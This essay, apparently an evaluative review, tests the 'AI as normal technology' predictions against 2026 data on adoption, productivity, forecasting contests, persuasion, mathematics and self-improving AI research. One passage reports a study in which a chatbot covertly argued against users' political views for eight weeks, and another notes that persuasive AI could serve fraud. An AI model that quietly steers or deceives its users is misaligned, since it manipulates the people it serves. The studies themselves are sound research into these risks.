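Surveys disagree about how many people use AI at work. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports a Gallup poll in which 52% of US employees used AI in their role and 15% used it daily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that 55% had used it for at least one of 11 tasks. But Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026) reports another study, which Gallup took part in, where 54% had never used it at work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting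 AI and related technologies?* lists another survey in which use at work has fallen. Following one survey over time is therefore more informative than comparing different surveys.

People also seem to use AI more to help with their existing work than to reorganise it. In the Gallup poll, users most often named writing and editing (51%) and search or research (49%), while 16% used it for coding and 16% for automation. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate.

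### A historian's view

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, thinks none of this is unusual. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026), a talk to fellow historians, he describes adoption as a social process driven by learning and the spread of information. Hype encourages people to experiment, but they keep using a tool only if it works for them. Early adopters show others what is possible. Most people wait until a tool's usefulness is obvious and easy to explain. Vinsel considers himself a slow adopter, though he thinks historians already know that AI is useful for their research.

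This fits the evidence that workers learn from experience. But it describes the order in which people adopt a technology and gives little indication of the pace, since the same steps could take five years or thirty. Vinsel also acknowledges that when employers impose a tool, managers are the ones who decide to adopt it. That route may be faster, and it is becoming more common. The share of employees who told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI rose from 41% to 47% in one quarter of 2026.

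### What firms report

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of American businesses whether they have used AI. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 40.7%, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

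Small changes in this survey's figures can be misleading. In September 2025 an investment firm's chart seemed to show large companies abandoning AI, because the share using it had slipped from about 14% to 12%. Two months later the bureau broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so earlier and later figures are not comparable. In October 2026 it changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", because of a presidential order.

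A separate survey of executives suggests that firms using AI accounted for 78% of employment at the end of 2025, when the Census Bureau estimated that 18% of firms used it. TechInformed, a trade publication, attributes the gap to large employers, which adopt earlier and have most of the workers, but the two surveys must also differ in what respondents count as use. Firms with fewer than 50 employees have 26.6% of the workforce, so if 18% of them used AI, practically every larger firm would have to use it for the total to reach 78%. The Census Bureau found that only about 30% of firms with 250 or more employees used it in early 2026.

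Firms that use AI mostly report that little has changed. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, which would be sizeable changes for an economy but far from a transformation.

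### Beside the computer and the internet

A fair comparison with earlier technologies has to use the same measure for each. The internet reached 60% of Americans in the seventh year after it opened to commercial use, while generative AI passed that level three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. *Computing Inequality* (1998), by the economists David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, reported that about a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and nearly half did in 1993. Computers therefore took about twelve years from the launch of the IBM PC to reach roughly the share of workers that generative AI reached in less than four.

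AI is spreading faster by number of users, partly because people already own the computers, phones and connections it runs on, which makes the speed less remarkable. It may be spreading more slowly by hours of use, since an office worker with a word processor probably used it for much of the day, whereas AI assists only about one working hour in sixteen.

The history of the PC also suggests when larger effects might follow. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, about eleven years after a quarter of workers had computers. AI passed that level by 2024, so if firms take as long to reorganise as they did with PCs, a similar surge would come around 2035. If the time from launch to surge shrinks in the same proportion as the time the technology takes to spread among users, it would come in about 2027. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which estimate is more accurate.

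### Productivity, output and jobs

The national figures for late 2026 show no surge in productivity. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

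The survey of workers gives a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed. The share of hours saved rose by 0.36 percentage points over the year to the second quarter of 2026. If workers had turned all the saved time into extra output, AI would account for about a sixth of a 2.1% gain. The true contribution is probably smaller, because people spend some of that time on other things. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't the bottleneck. Professionals who compete with one another, such as lawyers and scientists, may also use AI to produce more documents without much benefit to society.

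AI has a clearer effect on output through the construction of data centres. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building them has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% if the stock market boom that came with it is included. Most of the spending goes on imports, which limits the effect on GDP. Furman describes the signs of a productivity gain from AI as "debatable and not large". The construction boom reflects how much investors expect people to use AI in future, and it would look the same this year even if that use never came.

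US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above trend.

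The count of layoffs could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out people who were never hired. Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but the effect is hard to find across all firms. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their headcount over six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, slightly more had reported a change.

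### Where adoption has been fast

Some kinds of work, such as programming, have changed much faster. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of a widely used tool into another programming language in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

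These figures are closer to the national surveys than they appear. Engineers at Anthropic still direct and review the work, so a 90% share of the code is not a 90% share of the job, and writing 45 times as much code does not mean producing 45 times as much useful software. Anthropic also makes the model and has an exceptional number of staff who know how to use it. Across computer and mathematical jobs, people were actively using AI for 15.1% of their hours in spring 2026. An engineer who spends an hour instructing an agent that then writes code all day could fit both statistics.

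Still, programmers have changed how they work within about two years, whereas factories took forty years to exploit electricity. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan acknowledged that he and Kapoor had been writing about how lawyers or journalists should adapt, but people in his own field, software engineers and AI researchers, faced that question first.

Weather forecasting is a harder case for the normal technology view because a public agency quickly took up a new kind of AI in work where mistakes can kill people. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the centre ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, and that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Up to early September 2026, the model predicted storms' paths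 better than the centre's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026).

### Explanation or excuse

Software and hurricane forecasting have three things in common. First, results are easy to check, because programmers can run tests and meteorologists find out within days where a storm went. Rewriting a program is especially easy to check, since the old version shows what the new one should do. Second, the work is digital, so nobody has to rebuild a factory or try a drug on patients. Third, few outsiders have to approve the change. The hurricane centre's forecasters already compared several models, so they could add another and keep the final decision themselves.

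The hurricane case suggests that high stakes don't slow adoption on their own, but do when errors are hard to detect in time or when a system replaces a person's judgement instead of informing it. This refines the essay's argument about safety-critical work but doesn't overturn it.

An explanation is more convincing if it identifies beforehand where AI will spread quickly. In 2025, "AI as Normal Technology" argued that AI advances quickly where it can learn from harmless mistakes. But it also listed the need to write large amounts of code as one of the lasting obstacles, so it hardly predicted that software would change first.

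The task data from Bick and colleagues allow a broader test of the three conditions. Medical secretaries, who handle confidential records, use AI at a rate of 16.8%, while a common measure of how suitable their work is for AI predicts 61%. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for compliance, where errors are costly. Nobody reported using it to drive a truck or take blood. These results fit the conditions. But the conditions do not explain why 49.0% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI for their jobs and only 7.6% of receptionists do. Bick and colleagues suggest that people who have more freedom over how they work find more uses for it. The conditions therefore explain only part of the pattern, and defenders of slow diffusion would not be justified in dismissing every fast case as "the easy kind".

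The conditions can also change. A company can digitise its records, write automatic tests or use a second AI system to check the first, and each of these moves work into the fast category. Narayanan seems to expect much of this. In an interview quoted in Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. People would keep the work that nobody can specify, including deciding what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns". That leaves open how much of today's work people can specify that precisely and how soon AI will take it over. If most office work is easy to specify and check, the normal technology view could be right about hospitals and courts but wrong about the pace of change in much of the economy.

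### What would count against slow diffusion

A forecast of "decades" is too vague to test without intermediate figures. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, but it should be well above what present trends would produce. The share of working hours saved by AI will reach about 4% in mid-2030 if it keeps growing by the same amount each year, or about 7% if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

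| Measure | Latest figure | What would count against slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours saved by AI | 2.2% in Q2 2026 | 10% by mid-2030 |
| Tasks for which more than half of the workers who do them use AI | Under 3% in 2025–26 | A third by the end of 2029 |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.1% over the year to Q3 2026 | More than 4% a year for three years running, before 2031 |
| Firms reporting that AI changed their headcount within six months | 4.3% in winter 2025–26 | A quarter by the end of 2029 |

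The productivity threshold is high because growth of 4% a year would raise output per hour by almost half in a decade, and even the boom that began around 1995 was slower. It is also the measure least specific to AI, since a recession or an investment boom can move productivity for a year or two. The figures for tasks and hours would give an earlier signal. Conversely, if the share of hours saved is still below 4% in 2030, people who expected a transformation in the 2020s will have to explain why much better models made so little difference to ordinary work.

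Average adoption rates could still hide rapid adoption in consequential tasks, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept would count against them. Their claim would fail if, by 2030, most large hospitals or banks let AI make an important class of decisions without human review, but not if AI rapidly changed marketing and bookkeeping. Bick and colleagues, Gallup and the Census Bureau regularly survey whether people and firms use AI, but to test the claim they would also have to ask who makes the final decision.

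## Whether AI can outperform people who use tools

It will take years to find out whether AI changes the economy slowly, but researchers can already test two other predictions in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They think this is particularly true of teams of people, and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

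Forecasting and persuasion matter because an AI system that could foresee events far better than people, or talk them into anything, could turn its capability into power much more easily.

### Why elections might not be like chess

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to outperform people by a wide margin in relatively few real-world tasks. Chess is one, because it involves no luck and rewards fast calculation. They think forecasting and persuasion have a high *irreducible error*, meaning error that nobody can avoid because the outcome depends partly on chance. They also think trained people already perform close to the limit this sets.

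The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, illustrates such a limit. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². No forecaster can reduce the first term. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Even a perfect AI could therefore improve on the 60% forecast by only 0.01.

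But p depends on what the forecaster knows. If early results from one province raise the candidate's chance to 90%, a forecaster who has read them can expect a score of 0.09. Anyone who hasn't can expect a worse score, however good their judgement. AI might therefore beat people by finding more information, even if it reasoned no better.

The word "meaningfully" is also open to interpretation. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting. A forecaster is poorly calibrated if, for example, events she calls 90% likely happen only 80% of the time.

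### The argument with Scott Alexander

In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander and his colleagues argue that forecasting has no fixed "human level". Forecasting has improved within living memory. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war. Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", people who predict such events unusually well, and Metaculus then found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Alexander and his colleagues say a sceptic would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010 and at unassisted teams of superforecasters in 2020. They add that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where there was no selection for the best possible Brier score, a measure of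 forecasting accuracy.

Narayanan and Kapoor asked in return whether Alexander thought they were suggesting that a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict elections. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that irreducible error can change over time. Better polls and better training can lower it, and some of that training may come from research done with AI. Advances in AI can therefore help human forecasters as well as AI systems. They claim that forecasting needs only fairly simple computation, so a well-trained team with simple tools can achieve almost all the accuracy possible.

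This answers the argument from evolution but weakens the original case. If the limit moves whenever tools improve, being near it today is no reason to expect that people will keep up with AI. The prediction then depends on whether people can exploit new information as well as AI can. The prediction would also be impossible to refute if people's tools included the AI forecaster itself, since they could copy its answer. The essay's phrase "simple automated tools" is stricter and makes for a better test.

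Alexander has since taken the prediction more seriously. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he had thought about it longer than any of the pair's other predictions without finding a "decisive refutation". Another post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, discusses some of the best evidence that forecasting accuracy has a low limit, a study in which the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sport and 6% for films. Alexander objects that these percentages describe root mean squared error, which is hard to interpret. Someone who always knows which team has a 60% chance of winning has an error of 0.49, against 0.50 for someone who says 50% every time. A gambler could make a living from that 2% improvement. Alexander is about 70% confident that forecasting still has room to improve.

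### Bots against professional forecasters

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections or whether the United States will attack Iran. People took the top two places in spring 2026. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems came first and second in September, the first victory for AI.

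Luck has a large effect on rankings based on fifty questions. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten midway through the summer. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen, a company whose bots compete in the Cup. Another limitation is that the Cup ranks individual entrants, while the prediction is mainly about teams.

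Metaculus runs a more suitable comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the same questions. It combines each group's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. If the bots gave the outcome a 50% probability and the humans gave it 60%, the bots score about −18. The table combines results from Metaculus for 2024 and 2025, its spring 2026 analysis and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

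| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6, as implied by the p-value |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.25%, far too small to distinguish from chance. Metaculus warns against calling such a result a tie, because the data are also compatible with a modest lead for either side.

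Read literally, these results support the prediction, since AI has not outperformed the professionals. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot in the summer. But the results were unlikely to contradict the prediction while the bots were 20 points behind, so it is only now being tested. If people are close to the limit, the bots should level off near zero. Otherwise, they should pull ahead. The small change between spring and summer might be the start of a plateau, but two rounds a few months apart cannot show that. Alexander expects the question to be settled in two more years.

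The questions also cover much more than geopolitics. Typical ones asked how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. In spring the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers and lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions, though the samples were small. Questions about wars and elections are usually yes-or-no or multiple choice, so the overall average may overstate how well AI forecasts geopolitics, the subject of the prediction. Bots seem strongest in finance. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that one company's AI beat analysts' estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50.

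Critics have also questioned a similar claim about another benchmark, made in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but some independent figures also raise doubts about the parity claim. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price the benchmark had shown them, and that none, including the superforecasters, clearly did better.

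One would expect this if the error in market prices were already close to irreducible. But some markets evidently had room for improvement. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, mostly by taking easy profits that nobody had had time to take.

The comparison with chess is weakest on speed. De Neufville says that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Forecasting may need little calculation, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but it benefits from reading a great deal quickly, so speed could still give AI an advantage.

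Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least as good as the best people on standard forecasting questions. But the experts he consulted thought it still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions are the ones a government most needs to answer before it chooses a policy.

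### Donations, debates and self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion concerns getting people to act against their own self-interest, which most experiments do not test. They criticise *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, an earlier study of language models, for this reason. In some of its tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate without being manipulated. Neither result shows whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

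Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, report much stronger results in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These opponents were trained people of the sort the essay refers to, and the donations cost the donors money. But giving to a cause you have come to support is not against your interest in the usual sense, so the results do not contradict the prediction as worded.

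The reasoning behind it holds up less well. If professional canvassers had been close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, nobody could have done nearly three times as well. Persuading people to be generous is also similar to persuading them to harm themselves. A fraudster collecting for a fake charity can use the same words as an honest canvasser, and the victim gives for the same reasons, not knowing that the charity is fake. An AI system that is very good at raising money honestly would probably be good at raising it dishonestly too, unless its developer had trained it to refuse or the victim could check.

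*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

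This result is reassuring about chatbots that quietly steer their users, at least on a topic that comes up only occasionally. It is little evidence for or against the prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their opinion of a policy, and the study compared two ways of using AI rather than AI with a person. The 21-point shift also shows that people will change their minds a good deal when AI argues with them openly.

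Neither experiment tried to make people act against their own interest, and it would be wrong to talk participants out of their savings. For a closer test, researchers could give each participant £50, have either AI or a skilled salesperson try to sell them a lottery ticket worth £10 on average, and refund everyone afterwards. If AI sold far more tickets than the salespeople did, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

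### Mathematics

Mathematics research now resembles chess much more than it did when the essay appeared. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven with very little human help.

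A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about linear operators that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

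A proof is either right or wrong, so mathematics has no irreducible error of the kind that limits forecasting. In that respect these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction. But they attributed AI's superiority at chess to speed of calculation, and few people in 2025 would have said that mathematicians were limited by speed. If AI can solve such problems by trying many more ideas than a person has time to try, speed matters in more kinds of work than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed.

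AI's progress in mathematics also surprised forecasters. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the leading forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year. A single unlikely event proves little, but Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. They do not seem to be near the limit of possible accuracy, at least when forecasting AI progress.

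People can still improve on what AI finds. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refutes two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. An Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it. The essay expects people and AI to work together in this way.

### Diagnosis

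Medical diagnosis is closer to forecasting, because a doctor has to judge what is likely from incomplete evidence. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in Science, in which generalist physicians and an AI system called MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

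The hard cases exaggerate the gap, because a generalist facing one of them in a hospital would call a specialist. The emergency cases are a better test. The physicians got 53% of them wrong and the AI got 20% wrong, so at least three fifths of the physicians' errors were avoidable. Before the AI was tested, someone might have blamed those errors on the difficulty of the cases. Arguments from irreducible error generally have this problem, because nobody can tell how much error is unavoidable until somebody does better.

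The physicians could consult reference materials but not AI. The study therefore counts against the idea that people with ordinary tools are close to the limit in most fields, but it doesn't test the essay's broader claim that AI is no more intelligent than people who have its help. Simulated cases also don't test everything a doctor does, such as noticing that a patient is hiding something.

### What a fair contest would look like

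A better experiment would compare three groups on the same cases: AI alone, trained people with simple tools, and equally skilled people who can also use the AI. Comparing the first two would test the essay's prediction, and comparing the first and third would show whether people still contribute anything.

In that last comparison, the informative cases are those in which people overrule the AI. If a team of forecasters changes the AI's forecasts on 100 of 400 questions, researchers can score both the original and the changed forecasts for those 100. Human judgement is adding something if the changes make the forecasts more accurate. If they make them less accurate, the team would do better to accept the AI's forecasts, just as human partners of chess programs would generally do better to accept the program's moves.

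Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, and many top forecasters already use AI on their own. This also makes the existing contests harder to interpret, since a professional who used AI for research had more than simple tools. The bots also depend on people, who write the programs that control how a model searches and when it stops. Alexander cites a Metaculus estimate that such programs are worth about nine months of progress in the models themselves.

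A test of the forecasting prediction should use only geopolitical questions, and many more of them. If results vary as much as they did in the spring 2026 round, the test would need about 325 shared questions to distinguish an average lead of two points from chance. Researchers should also run it with different deadlines. If AI wins when everyone has an hour but not when everyone has a week, its advantage is speed, and people can make up for it when they have enough time, which governments in a crisis often lack.

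## Whether self-improving AI would break the pattern

AI's speed is most useful in work that a computer can score automatically, and that includes a good deal of AI research. For example, a program can measure whether a new training method produces a better model for the same cost. People who hold the superintelligence view expect AI to take over this research and then improve so quickly that the usual speed limits stop mattering.

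### How research speed could compound

Suppose a company takes twelve months to develop its first generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of the research that follows. The second generation then takes six months, the third three months and the fourth six weeks. These times never add up to more than 24 months, however many generations there are, so in theory the company makes unlimited progress within two years.

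Now suppose that a training run takes up three of the original twelve months and AI can't shorten it. Only the other nine months shrink, so the first four generations take 12, 7.5, 5.25 and about 4.1 months, and no generation takes less than three. Research becomes at most four times as fast as it was, and ten generations take four years.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the share of the work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster research as a whole can become. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster and can't help with the rest, research becomes about twice as fast. If it does nine tenths of the work a hundred times faster, research becomes about nine times as fast, which would still be a drastic change.

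Discoveries may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI's help would outweigh this. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model of a given ability takes less computing power to train. If efficiency rises by 1%, the rate of new improvements changes by

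d + (a × c) per cent.

Here d is the direct effect of earlier discoveries on the search for new ones, a is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, and c is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when capability rises by 1%. If d + ac is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and chips, and if it is below 1, growth tails off. For example, the invented values d = 0.4, a = 1 and c = 0.5 give 0.9, so growth tails off. Raising c to 0.7 gives 1.1, so growth accelerates.

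AI could therefore do all of the research without causing an intelligence explosion, if the difficulty of making new discoveries rose fast enough. It could also cause one while people still did part of the work.

The term "recursive self-improvement" hides this difference. According to a research note by METR (2026), some people use it for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, or for AI development without people. By the loosest definition, it has been happening for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines full recursive self-improvement as AI systems building their own successors, and says AI has not reached that point.

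### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow progress in methods

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument about slow effects would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, but they also give reasons to doubt that this will happen. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, yet researchers concentrate on popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer has dominated for most of the last ten years despite well-known limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that it is harder for new ideas to gain recognition in fields that publish more papers.

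Hardware and cost also limit progress. Neural networks became practical only once graphics chips were good enough, and newer techniques, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers, are expensive to run. Companies have become more secretive, so researchers learn less from one another.

Herding is probably the weakest of these reasons when the researchers are AI systems. People follow fashion partly because they need jobs, citations and approval from reviewers. A company with thousands of AI agents can assign some of them to test unfashionable ideas, though agents that learned from the existing literature may still favor the fashionable ones.

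Hardware is a more serious limit because testing each idea takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If AI produced ten times as many ideas, the company might just have a longer queue of experiments, although better researchers might also need fewer of them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers' thinking can replace computing power, using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model it replaces computing power easily, and in the other hardly at all.

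Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This counts against the expectation that methods, which include algorithms, would improve slowly. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the argument about hardware.

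### Cotra and Narayanan on how we would know

The month the essay appeared, Narayanan debated these questions with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later a researcher at METR. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* begins with the claim that AI must learn many jobs by doing them inside real organisations. Cotra suggests that practice elsewhere might replace most of this training. For example, after ten million rounds of various video games, an AI system might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. Narayanan agrees that it would count against his speed limit if skills learned in games carried over to open-ended work, or if developers could build truly convincing simulations.

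Narayanan and Cotra also explain AI's unreliability differently. Narayanan expects developers to improve reliability slowly, one application at a time, though he says this isn't logically necessary. Cotra thinks AI may be unreliable because it lacks one or two abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes. If it reached human level in those, it might become reliable at many jobs at once.

Cotra is most worried that companies will use AI almost entirely for further AI research and put little effort into products. People outside the companies would then see few effects for years, followed by a great many at once. If Cotra is right, we can learn very little about what is coming from slow adoption in hospitals and law firms. Narayanan thinks companies are unlikely to focus on research in this way because much of the learning has to happen while AI is being used.

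Cotra and Narayanan both wanted to know more about what happens inside AI companies. Cotra asked what Narayanan would think if AI systems at these companies were rapidly taking on the work of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving significant amounts of money. He replied that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He also supported rules that would make such evidence public.

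### From "gradual" to "unless and until"

Narayanan and Kapoor have returned to self-improvement several times since.

| Date | Their position |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI will gradually do more of AI research, and a single moment of breakthrough is unlikely |
| September 2025 | Researchers are "nowhere close" to self-improvement, and outside bottlenecks would still bind. A footnote adds that the thesis is likelier to be wrong if somebody achieves it |
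| July 2026 | Self-improvement is achievable in the lab. The framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity |
| November 2026 | Measuring progress towards self-improvement is the first item on STABL's research agenda |

The September 2025 statement comes from *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they keep finding more unsolved research problems in the way. Ten months later, Narayanan asked an audience of AI researchers in Seoul to suppose that a company built self-improving AI within the next year, and explained why he was not worried about it.

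In the Seoul keynote, he says a company could mean very different things by a claim of self-improving AI. It might mean that an AI system proposes many small changes to a model while a program tests them and keeps the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning automatic tuning of a model's settings. The strongest version of the claim would require AI to replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. In the near term, he expects gains in things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency.

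Narayanan also separates four goals that people often treat as one: self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies the others. He compares AI researchers to explorers sailing towards Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands from a distance but need separate names as they get closer. The distinctions are useful, but self-improvement could still make the other goals far more likely without guaranteeing any of them.

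Narayanan and Kapoor have made a concession about the speed of progress in methods. Their forecast has changed from "nowhere close" to "achievable in the lab", although the second phrase refers only to a narrow kind of self-improvement. They have mostly clarified their existing view of the effects, since Narayanan still says that nothing a company does in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

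The words "unless and until" nevertheless narrow the original claim, which was supposed to hold however fast methods improved. If the framework applies only until self-improvement makes AI's effects very different, such effects can't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor's joint statement with the *AI 2027* team is a firmer commitment, because it sets a ten-year period in which strong AGI would count against their view.

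### What changed inside AI companies in 2026

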